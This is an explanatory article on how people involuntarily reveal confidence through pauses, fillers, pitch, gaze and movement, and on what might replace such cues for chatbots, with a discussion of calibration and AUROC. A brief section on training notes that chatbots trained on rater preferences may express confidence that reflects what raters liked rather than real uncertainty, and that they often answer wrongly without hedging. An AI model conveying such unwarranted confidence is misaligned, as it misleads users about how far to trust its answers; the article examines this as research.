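# Involuntary confidence signals in humans and their possible replacements in AI systems

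## What is an involuntary confidence signal, and what would have to replace it?

An involuntary confidence signal is something a person does while speaking that unintentionally shows how sure they are. People pause before an answer they doubt, say "um", look away, or let their pitch rise at the end as if asking a question. Listeners use these signals, often without noticing, to decide how much to believe what they hear. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer many questions that people used to ask each other, but their text reads just as smoothly when it is wrong.

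Suppose someone at a pub quiz asks what year the Suez Canal opened. One teammate looks at the ceiling, says "um", and after two seconds offers "1869?" with a rising voice. Another says "1869" almost before the question is over. Both are right, but the asker has learned that the first teammate is unsure of the date and that the second is probably confident. The asker then types the question into a chatbot, which answers 1869 in a neat sentence. If the chatbot had wrongly answered 1859, the year digging began, its answer would have been worded just as confidently, so the asker can't tell from the wording how far to trust the date.

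Few chatbots today would get such a famous date wrong, but on harder questions they have given wrong answers with little sign of doubt. In March 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave several chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the headline, publisher and date. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time and never declined to answer. It hedged, or weakened a claim with words such as "it's possible", in only 7.5% of its responses. Models have improved since then, but a lower error rate does not help a reader find the errors that remain. Ulmer and colleagues add that people who consult a chatbot because they don't know a subject are badly placed to judge whether its answer is plausible.

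### Confidence and accuracy

Confidence is the probability that a speaker or model assigns to its own answer being correct. Accuracy is whether, or how often, the answers are correct. The listener wants to know about accuracy but can observe, at best, signs of confidence. A pause therefore helps the listener only if speakers pause more when they are less confident, and are less confident when they are more likely to be wrong. Someone who firmly but mistakenly believes that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 will say so without pausing.

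Researchers measure the link between confidence and accuracy in two ways, and a person can easily do well on one and badly on the other. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. If a person is well calibrated, 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how reliably a person is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

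Two quiz players, Ana and Ben, each answer ten questions and get seven right. Ana says she is 70% sure every time, so her calibration is perfect, but her ratings are useless for finding her three mistakes. Ben says he is 100% sure of each right answer and 99% sure of each wrong one, a pattern taken from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). His calibration is very poor, since the answers he rates at 99% are never right, but anyone who knew his habits could use his ratings to find every error.

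The usual score for discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ana scores 0.5, which is chance, and Ben scores 1.0, which is perfect. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, give 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on multiple-choice questions. A common score for calibration, the expected calibration error, groups answers by their stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Ana's error is zero and Ben's is about 30 percentage points.

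AUROC has a weakness when used to compare how well two speakers know themselves. Servajean and Servajean point out that someone who is better at the task has more information to base confidence on, and so tends to score higher for that reason alone. Psychologists correct for this by dividing a measure called meta-d′ by a measure of skill at the task; a ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings used all the information available. For a listener who only wants to know which answers to check, the uncorrected AUROC is the right measure.

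A pause can help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it is not a probability, so it cannot be well or badly calibrated until a listener turns it into a degree of belief. The listener may do that badly even when the pause is informative.

### Cues, signals and the case of "um"

Most involuntary confidence signals are, strictly speaking, cues. In the study of animal communication, a signal is something an animal does because of its effect on others, while a cue is anything others happen to be able to use. In Cartmill's examples, a predator may take a pigeon's limp from an injured leg as a cue to its health, while the broken-wing display that some other birds perform, which leads predators away from the nest, is a signal. The sociologist Erving Goffman made a similar distinction in people between the expression a person gives and the expression they give off. An involuntary confidence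 cue is therefore a behaviour that varies with a person's confidence but that the person does not produce in order to inform anyone.

In *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1957) distinguished natural from nonnatural meaning. Spots that mean measles have natural meaning: if they mean measles, the patient has measles, and it makes no sense to add that he hasn't. Three rings on the bell of a bus have nonnatural meaning. They mean that the bus is full, but one can add that the conductor has made a mistake. Much nonnatural meaning rests on convention, as the bell's does, but Grice avoided the word "conventional" because some gestures mean something without any convention behind them. On his account, a person means something by an act when they intend it to produce a belief in an audience, partly through the audience's recognising that intention.

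In Grice's example, an onlooker can treat a spontaneous frown as a natural sign of displeasure without considering what the frowner wanted. A deliberate frown may be just as convincing, but only if the onlooker thinks it was meant to convey displeasure. Most pauses are like the spontaneous frown, while the words "I'm fairly sure" are like the deliberate one, and their value depends on whether the speaker is competent and honest.

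Researchers disagree about whether speakers produce "uh" and "um" intentionally. Linguists have long called them filled pauses, because the speaker fills the hesitation with a sound, and one school regards them as only symptoms of trouble in speaking. In *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*, Clark and Fox Tree (2002) argued that they are English words, which speakers use to announce a short delay ("uh") or a longer one ("um"). In the British conversations they studied, silence followed 61% of the ums and 28% of the uhs. Corley and Stewart concluded in 2008 that there was little evidence that speakers produce hesitations intentionally. In a later reply to critics, *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um*, Clark and Fox Tree answer that this conclusion rested only on how listeners react, which cannot show what speakers plan. They also argue from pronunciation that people say "thee-yuh", not "thuh-uh",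 so they must have planned the "uh" before they began the "the".

The evidence from speaking seems to favor Clark and Fox Tree. But even if they are right, "um" signals a delay, and the listener still has to infer the reason for it. The speaker may doubt the answer, but may also be hunting for a word or holding on to their turn. An "um" can therefore be both a signal of delay and an involuntary cue to doubt.

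Prosody (the pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm of speech) raises the same difficulty. In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) note that researchers have typically recorded people who were deliberately expressing certainty or doubt. Such recordings cannot show whether a doubtful tone is fundamentally a natural sign or a signal. Goupil and colleagues think it is probably a natural sign, because the features of a doubtful voice closely resemble those that mental effort produces.

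### What a pause is worth

Grice's test for natural meaning is too strict for pauses. "He paused, but he knew it perfectly well" is an ordinary thing to say, whereas "those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles" is a contradiction. A pause makes it less likely that the speaker knows the answer without ruling it out, and simple arithmetic shows how much less likely.

Suppose that a speaker answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and pauses for a long time before 20% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. These numbers are invented, but the direction is realistic. Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues*, cite earlier findings that people say "uh" and "um" when unsure of their answers. In this example, the 100 answers divide as follows.

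| | Right | Wrong | Total | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long pause | 14 | 18 | 32 | 44% |
| No long pause | 56 | 12 | 68 | 82% |
| All answers | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70% |

Before hearing how the speaker answers, the listener should put the chance of a right answer at 70%. After a long pause the chance falls to 14 in 32, or 44%, and without one it rises to 56 in 68, or 82%. The pause carries information in the sense that it changes the listener's estimate. A prompt answer does too, which is easy to forget because nothing seems to have happened.

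The same result follows from odds. The speaker starts at 7 to 3 in favour of being right. A long pause is three times as common before wrong answers as before right ones, so it divides the odds by three and leaves 7 to 9. The size of this change depends only on the ratio between the two pause rates. If the speaker paused before 60% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the pauses would be frequent and noticeable but would leave the odds at 7 to 3. This is why a listener does better with a familiar speaker, whose ordinary pace they know.

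This pause ranks right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70, which equals the speaker's accuracy only by coincidence. It is a decent cue but far from reliable, since the speaker doesn't pause before 12 of the 30 wrong answers and does pause before 14 of the right ones.

How informative a cue is also depends on how much doubt there was to begin with. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how informative a confidence report is by how much it reduces uncertainty about whether the answer was correct, and allows for there being little uncertainty to reduce when a speaker is nearly always right. If someone who gets 99% of answers right had the same pausing habits, a long pause would lower the chance that an answer is right only to 97%. As AI systems become more accurate on a given kind of question, a cue of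 fixed quality will therefore mostly flag answers that are correct.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", where the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then samples, meaning that it picks one token at random according to these probabilities. If it picks "all", it adds the word to the text and runs the model again, and "the" then has a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict the next token on an enormous body of text, then train it to follow instructions and produce the kind of response that people prefer. Many also train it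 on problems with a clear right answer, such as mathematics, so that it writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the broader practice of giving models more computation while they answer as widespread among developers.

The printed text doesn't show the probabilities, so "All" at 0.44 and "the" at 0.77 look the same. In the quiz example, the asker would have seen the identical sentence whether the model had put 0.99 on 1869, or 0.55 on 1869 and 0.40 on 1859. Something inside the system therefore varies from answer to answer, and the ordinary chat window hides it. It may not vary with the truth, because a token's probability is the chance that it comes next, and that can be low merely because there are several good ways to word a true sentence.

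### Four tests for a replacement

A machine analogue is a measurable property of an AI system's output or computation that might serve the same purpose as an involuntary cue. Candidates include token probabilities and the length of the reasoning trace. Four tests for such candidates follow from what makes a human pause useful, though human pauses do not fully pass all four.

The property must vary with correctness. A warning under every answer that the chatbot can make mistakes fails this test because it appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help readers judge whether a particular answer is right. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), how well models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones depends on the task and the subject, so a measure that works on trivia needs checking again on medicine.

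The signal must also arise without anyone choosing it for its effect. With a chatbot, that choice can happen in training, without any intent on the model's part. If people prefer answers that sound confident, training on their preferences makes such answers more common, regardless of how likely the model is to be right. Steyvers and Peters suggest this as a possible reason language models so rarely express uncertainty. A chatbot's "I think" may therefore reflect what raters liked more than how uncertain the answer was.

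The signal must also be hard to fake, even when someone would gain by faking it. A tiger that scratches a tree trunk high up gives honest evidence of its size, because a small tiger cannot reach. Human hesitation is easier to fake. Anyone can pause on purpose, and Goupil and colleagues observe that a speaker may deliberately imitate the sound of effortless speech to seem certain. Speakers cannot make themselves recall a half-forgotten date any faster, though they can always blurt out a guess. A chatbot's developer could fake hesitation more easily still, by adding a delay or a hedge to every answer with a few lines of code.

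Finally, the signal must reach the listener alongside the claim it concerns. The teammate's "um" came directly before "1869", so everyone knew what the doubt was about. If one of the twenty claims in a chatbot's answer is wrong, the reader can't locate it from a single score for the whole answer. The reader never sees a probability that stays in a developer's log. Until readers have a better signal, they will keep judging answers by whatever they can see. Steyvers and Peters suggest that people without expertise may be especially influenced by surface features, such as an answer's length or its lack of expressed doubt.

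## What do people give away about how sure they are?

Most of what psychologists know about involuntary confidence cues comes from a type of experiment in which people answer general-knowledge questions. Vicki Smith and Herbert Clark ran the best-known version in 1993, and *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty* (Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues, 2003) describes its three steps. An experimenter first asked each participant 40 factual questions in conversation, such as which sport awards the Stanley Cup. The participants then went through the questions again and rated how sure they were that they would recognise the right answer. Finally, they took a multiple-choice test on all 40, which showed whether they could.

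The rating in the second step measures the feeling of knowing, which is a person's sense that they know an answer, even if they can't recall it. This is similar to confidence but not identical. Someone who can't think of the capital of Australia may still be certain they would pick out Canberra from a list.

When Smith and Clark's participants had a weak feeling of knowing, they answered more slowly and more often let their pitch rise at the end. They also said "uh" and "um" more and added face-saving remarks such as "I guess". But they said "I don't know" faster when the feeling of knowing was weaker. A person who has never followed ice hockey can give up at once on a question about the Stanley Cup, while a person with the answer on the tip of their tongue keeps trying. Brennan and Williams (1995) replicated the study in the first experiment of *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, then played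 the recordings to listeners.

### How large the differences are

Krahmer and Swerts (2005), in *How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech*, followed the same procedure in the Netherlands with a camera. They filmed 20 adults each answering 40 questions from an intelligence test and Trivial Pursuit. The experimenter sat behind a screen so participants couldn't read the right answer from anyone's face. Four annotators marked which cues appeared in each of the 800 replies, without using the ratings. The table gives the average feeling of knowing, on a scale from 0 to 1, for replies with and without each cue.

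| Cue | Answers with it | Answers without it | "I don't know" with it | "I don't know" without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Uh" or "um" | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Delay | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| High pitch at the end | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Eyebrow movement | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Smile | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| "Funny face" | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

For answers, every difference except the one for smiling was statistically significant. For "I don't know", only the differences for "um" and delay were significant, but the adults gave just 96 such replies, so the other figures in those columns are based on very little data.

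Speakers' average confidence differs only modestly between answers with and without a given cue. Adults who said "um" while answering were still fairly sure, with an average feeling of knowing of 0.81. The "funny face", a marked expression such as stretched lips with widened eyes, went with the lowest ratings, but only ten of the 20 speakers provided enough data to compare answers with and without one. A listener learns more from several cues together. Speakers tended to be less sure of answers that contained more cues. The average correlation was −0.41, so the number of cues accounts for about a sixth of the variation in a typical speaker's ratings.

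The adults were also less sure when they were wrong. Their average feeling of knowing was 0.94 for questions they answered correctly and 0.70 for those they answered wrongly, so they were still fairly sure of their wrong answers.

Delay was the strongest vocal cue. In *The Look of (Un)confidence* (2019), Canadian students answered 20 questions that most people can answer and 20 that many can't. They took an average of 5.05 seconds to finish answering the easier questions and 9.88 seconds for the harder ones, measured from the end of the question. Times for the harder questions also varied much more, so some of those answers still came quickly.

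Krahmer and Swerts also tested 21 children aged seven and eight, using 30 easier questions. The children seemed to know how sure they were about as well as the adults did, with an average feeling of knowing of 0.96 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones, but they showed it less. Their average was 0.74 for answers given after a delay and 0.94 for those without one, while "um" made no reliable difference. If people said "um" simply because memory fails, we would expect children to use it as adults do. Perhaps they learn this use later. It could still be involuntary in adults, since people do many learned things without meaning to, such as speaking with an accent.

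### Why people look away

Swerts and colleagues also recorded where the same 20 adults looked. When the adults looked up during an answer, their feeling of knowing averaged 5.94 on the original scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.47 when they didn't. The differences for looking down and looking to the side were similar. The pattern again reversed when they said "I don't know", with an average of 3.92 when they looked up and 2.41 when they didn't. Looking up therefore seems to go with searching for an answer more than with doubt.

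Looking away could also be a sign of embarrassment, since a person who is struggling may not want to meet the questioner's eye. *Averting the Gaze Disengages the Environment and Facilitates Remembering* (Glenberg et al., 1998) reports five experiments on why people look away. People did so more often as the thinking became harder, and embarrassment couldn't fully explain this. Glenberg and his colleagues argued that shutting out the surroundings leaves more attention for remembering.

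*Helping Children Think*, from the University of Stirling, reports that people look away mostly while thinking, less while speaking and very little while listening. This suggests that shyness alone doesn't explain the habit, since a person who was only shy would presumably look away while listening too.

But embarrassment may still play some part. In *Gaze aversion*, Doherty-Sneddon and Phelps (2005) questioned 36 eight-year-olds on subjects such as arithmetic and their own memories, either face to face or over a live video link. The children looked away more when the questioner was in the room. This fits both explanations, because a person in the room is more distracting and more embarrassing to fail in front of than a person on a screen.

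### How a hard search produces the cues

The delay before an answer is the easiest cue to explain, since a longer search through memory takes more time. It is less obvious why the delay should match how sure the person feels. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) proposes that people judge whether they know something by trying to recall it, because they have no separate way to check what their memory contains. They rely on how much comes to mind and how easily, whether or not it is correct. On this account, a slow and patchy search causes both the delay and the weak feeling of knowing, so the speaker reveals uncertainty without deciding to.

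Koriat's account also fits the ratings for wrong answers. A person who gives the wrong name has at least had a name come to mind, and so should feel surer than someone who can only say "I don't know". In the Dutch experiment, the average ratings were 0.70 for wrong answers and 0.43 for "I don't know". Koriat's account also explains why a confident error is hard to hear. If the wrong answer comes to mind quickly and easily, the speaker feels sure of it and doesn't hesitate.

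The other cues follow less directly from the search for an answer. A speaker who has no word ready may say "um" to hold their turn, and may look at the ceiling to concentrate. The final rise in pitch fits worst, because by the end of "1869?" the speaker has already found an answer. The rise seems more like a request for confirmation, which would normally need a listener.

People can also be slow to find an answer for reasons other than doubt. *Response planning during question-answering* (2024) compared questions that have one possible answer, such as which tourist attraction in Paris is very tall, with questions that have many, such as the name of a Shakespeare play. People answered more quickly when only one answer was possible. Someone who pauses to choose between *Hamlet* and *Macbeth* doesn't doubt that Shakespeare wrote both, but a listener would have to consider the question as well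 as the speaker to realise this.

Hesitation may also cause some of the doubt. In the quiz experiments, people rated their feeling of knowing after they had answered, so they may have noticed themselves struggling and lowered the rating. The Cognitive Science Society's *Why does a speech pause make us doubt* describes a study in which people thought aloud about questions such as how many eyes a bee has, then rated their confidence. Confidence was lower when people said "uh" and "um" more, and higher when they used hand gestures, such as forming a circle for the bee's eye. But when people both hesitated and gestured a lot, their confidence was higher still. So an "um" may not be a sign of doubt when the speaker is also gesturing a lot.

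For a listener, whether speakers hesitate on purpose matters more than whether doubt causes hesitation or hesitation causes doubt. The direction of cause matters little because the two go together either way.

### Whether the cues are involuntary

Smith and Clark thought that speakers had two social reasons to show doubt. Answering without any sign of doubt implies certainty, which is misleading if the speaker is unsure. Speakers who show doubt also look less foolish if their answer turns out to be wrong. The reversed pattern for "I don't know" can't rule out these social reasons. A long pause before giving up may come from a long search, but it also lets the questioner see that the speaker nearly had the answer.

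In *Vocal signs of confidence*, Kimble and Seidel (1991) had participants answer multiple-choice trivia questions aloud and say how confident they were. They varied whether an audience was present and how large it was. More confident participants answered faster and louder, and the audience made no difference. This is good evidence that speed and loudness don't depend on having someone to impress. The evidence would be stronger if participants hadn't also stated their confidence, because that gave them less reason to show it in other ways.

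*Acoustic Correlates of Speaker Confidence* (Duchi, Kristoff and colleagues, 2015), a later experiment, points the other way. Speakers gave clearer cues when they were under more social pressure, and the researchers concluded that speakers may be communicating their confidence intentionally, for the listener's benefit. That is possible, but pressure also makes people nervous, and nervous people may find it harder to remember things. They would then hesitate more without intending to communicate anything. Having other people present may well strengthen cues that speakers also produce when they are alone.

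*Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody* (Goupil and Aucouturier, 2021) reports the most thorough test of speakers on their own. It also addresses a problem with quizzes. On an easy question, a person has good information, is usually right and feels confident, so a quiz can't show which of these affects the voice.

Goupil and Aucouturier tested 40 people, each alone, on 256 trials. On every trial, a made-up word such as "bazin" flashed on a screen for 16 milliseconds, followed by a jumble of symbols. The researchers started the symbols between 16 and 116 milliseconds after the word appeared, and longer delays made the word easier to see. The participant then saw two similar words, such as "bazin" and "bizan", said aloud which one had appeared, and rated from 1 to 4 how well they had seen it and how confident they were.

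For each spoken word, the researchers therefore controlled how much evidence the person had, knew whether the answer was right, and had a confidence rating. After they removed unclear recordings, 9,033 answers remained. They measured the length of each word, and its pitch and loudness in 20 successive slices. They then used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant.

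Pitch rose and then fell in confident answers, and fell and then rose in doubtful ones. The average pitch of the word hardly differed, so only the shape of the melody revealed the speaker's confidence. Towards the end of the word, pitch depended on confidence alone. This counts heavily against the idea that people need someone to ask before they use a rising ending, since they used it in an empty room, though they knew they were being recorded and may have had a future listener in mind. In a student thesis, Velthuizen also found rising endings on doubtful answers and on wrong ones, but only when Dutch speakers answered in Dutch, not in unfamiliar Italian. The cue may therefore be weaker when people speak a language they barely know.

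The spoken length of the word also varied with confidence, while loudness seemed to vary with accuracy. Confident answers were louder overall, but when the analysis included both confidence and correctness, only correctness had a significant effect. The evidence for this contrast is thin, because the two effects could easily be the same size. Being right raised loudness by an estimated 0.07 standardised units, and moving from the lowest confidence rating to the highest raised it by about 0.04, each with a standard error of about 0.03.

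### Accuracy that the speaker doesn't notice

More surprisingly, among answers with similar confidence ratings, pitch in the first half of the word was higher when the answer was right than when it was wrong. Pitch therefore carried some information about accuracy that the speakers had not used in their ratings.

Goupil and Aucouturier trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using recordings of the speakers. It gave each recording the label shared by most of the recordings that were most similar to it. Half the answers were right and half were wrong, so random guessing would score about 50%. The classifier scored 54.5% across all answers. It did best, at 60.2%, on answers that speakers had rated as fully confident, and performed at chance on those with a confidence rating of 2. When the task was to detect confidence instead of accuracy, it scored 56.3%.

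These scores are low. The invented quiz player who pauses before 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones would give a listener about 70% on the same kind of test. But the program scored best on answers that speakers rated as fully confident, which is where a listener most needs help because the ratings can't distinguish between those answers. The program could detect the difference, but that doesn't establish whether people can hear it.

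Participants who were better at the task showed their confidence and accuracy more clearly in their pitch. General overconfidence made no detectable difference. Goupil and Aucouturier therefore suggest that an overconfident person's voice may be a better guide than their words. But with only 40 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of overconfidence.

### When slow answers are the good ones

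Goupil and Aucouturier's participants took longer to say the word when they were confident, which contradicts earlier work. In *The voice of confidence* (1973), a speaker who read texts in a confident voice spoke rapidly, with few, short pauses. That speaker was acting and may have performed what people expect confidence to sound like. Goupil and Aucouturier instead attribute the difference to their participants having to answer quickly.

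Time pressure can change whether fast or slow answers are more often wrong, because people can trade accuracy for speed. Suppose a person collects evidence until they have enough to choose between two words. If they are in no hurry, they answer quickly when they see the words clearly and slowly when they don't, so their slow answers are more often wrong, as is usually the case in a quiz. Under pressure, the same person will sometimes guess before they have enough evidence. If half their answers are guesses that take half a second and are right 50% of the time, and the other half take a full second and are right 80% of the time, their fast answers are less likely to be right.

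This is a plausible explanation for why confident words were longer, but the experiment didn't test it. The argument is about how long people take to decide, whereas Goupil and Aucouturier measured how long the word took to pronounce. They suggest repeating the experiment with different amounts of time pressure, which would settle the question. People may simply pronounce a word more fully when they are sure of it and mumble when they aren't.

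## How well do listeners read these cues?

Involuntary cues only help a listener who notices them and draws the right conclusion. Brennan and Williams tested this in their second experiment by playing listeners the recorded replies from their quiz. For each reply, listeners rated how likely the speaker was to know the answer, a judgment called the feeling of another's knowing.

Listeners gave lower ratings when an answer came after a long delay or ended on a rising pitch. When the speaker gave no answer, they gave higher ratings after a long delay. Koriat and Ackerman (2010), in *Metacognition and mindreading*, note that in both cases the listeners' judgments agreed with the speakers' own ratings.

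Listeners seem to treat a delay as a sign that the speaker is searching for something, and then consider how the search ended, rather than simply assuming that a slow answer means ignorance. A long silence before "I don't know" suggests that the speaker had something in memory to look for.

A speaker who hesitates may sound doubtful in other ways too, so natural recordings can't show that the delay itself changed the ratings. In a third experiment, Brennan and Williams edited the recordings so that replies came after either one second or five. The longer delay still lowered ratings for answers and raised them for non-answers. Pauses filled with "uh" or "um" shifted ratings in the same directions as silent ones, but more strongly.

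Brennan and Williams found no sign that "uh" and "um" meant different things to listeners. This is compatible with Clark and Fox Tree's view that "um" signals a longer delay, because a listener could expect a longer wait without thinking the speaker knows less.

### Faces and hands

In conversation, listeners can usually see the speaker too. Krahmer and Swerts cite earlier work in which people judged uncertainty more accurately when speakers showed it in both face and voice. In the second part of their own study, adults and children watched replies from the filmed quizzes and estimated how sure each speaker was. Both groups judged adult speakers more accurately than child speakers, as we would expect if children show their doubt less.

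The children also judged speakers' certainty less accurately than the adults did. Krahmer and Swerts had expected the two groups to do about equally well, because by age four children can distinguish certainty from uncertainty when a speaker marks it explicitly. Children apparently take longer to learn to read cues such as a delay or a raised eyebrow.

Listeners seem to make less use of hand gestures. *Assessing others' knowledge through their speech disfluencies and gestures* (Avcı, Özer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on whether gestures change how knowledgeable a hesitant speaker seems. In the first, as described in Dolan's *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies* (2025), 42 Turkish-speaking adults watched clips of people giving directions. They gave lower ratings to speakers who said "um", repeated themselves or corrected a word,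 but gestures made no significant difference.

Those clips also differed in clothing, facial expression and background noise, so the researchers hired an actress for the second experiment. She gave directions either fluently or with scripted stumbles, while keeping her hands still, drawing shapes in the air to match her words, or moving her hands only in time with her speech. The 43 viewers rated her as less knowledgeable when she stumbled, whatever her hands were doing. This was true even of viewers who said they usually notice gestures.

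These viewers may have been ignoring useful information. In the think-aloud study, people who both hesitated and gestured a lot were surer of their answers, so a viewer who considered only the hesitation would underestimate their confidence. But giving directions is a different task, and clips of two or three sentences may be too short for gestures to affect viewers' judgments.

### What a doubtful voice sounds like

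A hesitant speaker may talk more slowly, more quietly and at a higher pitch all at once, so it is hard to tell from natural speech which of these features listeners hear as doubt. Goupil and colleagues avoided this problem with reverse correlation, in which a computer alters sounds at random and researchers infer from listeners' choices which alterations matter. Their four studies included 115 listeners in total.

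The study used ten made-up words spoken by a man and a woman. Software flattened the pitch of the recordings and gave them all the same loudness and length. It then randomly made each part of a word a little higher or lower, louder or softer, and longer or shorter. The pitch typically changed by about a semitone.

In the first study, 20 French listeners compared pairs of these altered recordings. Both recordings in a pair were of the same speaker saying the same word, so only the random changes could explain a preference. Each listener judged the same 880 pairs in two sessions a week apart. In one, they chose the version that sounded more certain, and in the other, the version in which the speaker seemed to be lying.

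The researchers then averaged the pitch, loudness and length of the chosen versions at each point in the word, and subtracted the averages for the rejected versions. Suppose a listener thinks a voice sounds certain when its pitch drops at the end, and ignores everything else. Over 880 pairs, the versions she chooses will end at a lower pitch on average than the ones she rejects, so the difference in pitch will be negative at the end of the word. It will be close to zero at the start, because the starting pitch didn't influence her choices. This pattern shows what she was listening for. If she had chosen at random, the difference would be close to zero throughout.

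Voices sounded doubtful when they rose in pitch, began more quietly, were slower, and varied more in pitch and speed. The average pitch of the word had no detectable effect on whether it sounded certain or honest.

Listeners were right to attend to the melody of speech, which also revealed the confidence of people who spoke alone. But those speakers said the words they were sure of more slowly, so a listener who associates slow speech with doubt would have misread them.

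A doubtful voice and a lying voice had almost the same profile. In 61.4% of pairs, listeners chose the same version as both more certain and more honest, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the researchers repeated a tenth of the pairs without telling them, listeners made the same choice 69.9% of the time for certainty and 66.3% for honesty. At that level of consistency, even listeners who used exactly the same standard for both judgments would choose the same version only about 68% of the time. An honest person who is unsure may therefore sound much like a liar.

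In the second study, Goupil and colleagues found that listeners interpreted the same sounds differently when they suspected deceit. They told 20 people that the speakers had been answering questions of varying difficulty, and 17 of them rated the doubtful and lying patterns as less certain. They told another 20 that the speakers were playing poker and might be bluffing. Eight of these thought the doubtful-sounding speakers were lying, but seven thought the confident-sounding ones were, presumably because they expected bluffers to sound sure.

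Listeners also had little insight into how they made their judgments. When Goupil and colleagues asked these 40 people how a confident speaker sounds, most said the voice would be lower and louder, although average pitch had made no difference in the first study. They disagreed about whether pitch would rise or fall, which had made a difference. Researchers therefore can't rely on asking people which cues they use.

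### Whether people have to learn the sound of doubt

People who don't know French also seem to recognise the doubtful tone, which suggests that it isn't a French convention. Goupil and colleagues played the recordings to 22 native English speakers and 21 native Spanish speakers with no exposure to French. Both groups' ratings of certainty closely resembled those of the French listeners. Another 12 people, whose languages included Japanese, Mandarin and Marathi, gave similar ratings.

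This supports the idea that a doubtful tone is a natural sign of mental effort. But all three of the larger groups spoke European languages, which share many intonation patterns. Goupil and colleagues suggest testing more speakers of tonal languages, where pitch distinguishes words, and speakers of dialects where ordinary statements often end on a rise. Speakers of any language could also have learned the connection by noticing that people who sound doubtful are often wrong.

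The doubtful tone also affects people who have no reason to listen for it. Forty French listeners heard six made-up words in a row, then saw three written words and picked the one they had heard. Nobody had mentioned tone of voice to them. They remembered words spoken in a doubtful or lying tone slightly better, and responded to them about a twentieth of a second faster.

The doubtful tone seems to have attracted listeners' attention, though one might have expected them to filter out information that sounds unreliable. Goupil and colleagues point out that this could help a listener catch a doubtful claim in the moment but would be harmful if the claim stayed in memory for longer. Their experiment tested memory only over a few seconds.

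Brain recordings suggest that people respond to these differences very early. Jiang, working with Marc Pell at McGill University, asked six actors and public speakers to record statements in voices that were confident, close to confident, unconfident or neutral. On average, 60 listeners rated the confident voices 4.5, the close-to-confident ones 3.5 and the unconfident ones 2.3. They rated the neutral voices 4.0, even though the speakers weren't trying to convey any particular confidence level. Listeners seem to assume that a speaker is fairly confident unless they hear signs of doubt, and readers may assume the same of a chatbot's even prose.

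Jiang and Pell measured electrical activity in listeners' brains. Responses to confident and unconfident voices differed after only 200 milliseconds. When the statements also began with a phrase such as "I'm confident" or "perhaps", the difference appeared after 100 milliseconds.

When a speaker said "I'm confident" but continued in an unconfident voice, listeners showed activity in brain areas that Jiang associates with resolving conflict. When a speaker said "maybe" but continued in a confident voice, listeners showed activity in areas that Jiang associates with working out hidden intentions. The second interpretation is plausible, since someone who says "maybe" in a confident voice could be holding something back. But activity in a brain area is only indirect evidence of what someone is thinking.

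The speakers in these studies were acting, so the results don't show how well people would judge someone who is really unsure. The actors' confident voices were lower-pitched and quieter than their unconfident ones, whereas Goupil and colleagues found that average pitch had no effect and that a louder start made a voice sound more certain. Actors may add features that make them sound authoritative.

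### Reading confidence from movement

People can judge others' confidence without hearing them speak. In *Inferring subjective states through the observation of actions*, Patel, Fleming and Kilner (2012) showed participants two images and asked which contained a patch that stood out from the others. Participants answered by picking up a marble and putting it into one of two holes, then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They moved the marble faster when they were more confident.

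Thirteen people who had done the task then watched video clips of two others doing it and guessed how confident those two were. Each clip started 300 milliseconds before the hand moved, so viewers couldn't tell how long the person had hesitated. They still rated faster movements as more confident, and their ratings tended to match those of the people in the clips. They could also distinguish right decisions from wrong ones better than chance, though less well than the people who had made the decisions. Averaging the viewers' ratings, after adjusting for those who generally rated high or low, gave a better result than any one viewer's ratings.

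Patel and colleagues think that viewers compared each movement with how they would have made it themselves. Eleven of the 13 viewers fitted a pattern in which those who moved more slowly than the people in the clips rated those people as more confident than themselves, and those who moved faster rated them as less confident. But slow movers also tended to be less confident, so they would have rated the people in the clips as more confident than themselves even if every viewer had given those people the same ratings.

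A second finding is better evidence. Viewers whose own speed was more closely tied to their confidence also relied more on speed when judging others. This may partly reflect how people use rating scales, since someone who uses the whole scale will show larger differences in both tasks. *Linking differences in action perception with differences in action execution* reports a later study that had a wider range of speeds because it included patients with movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. People's judgments of an action were again related to how they performed it themselves, and a general difficulty in seeing speed couldn't explain this.

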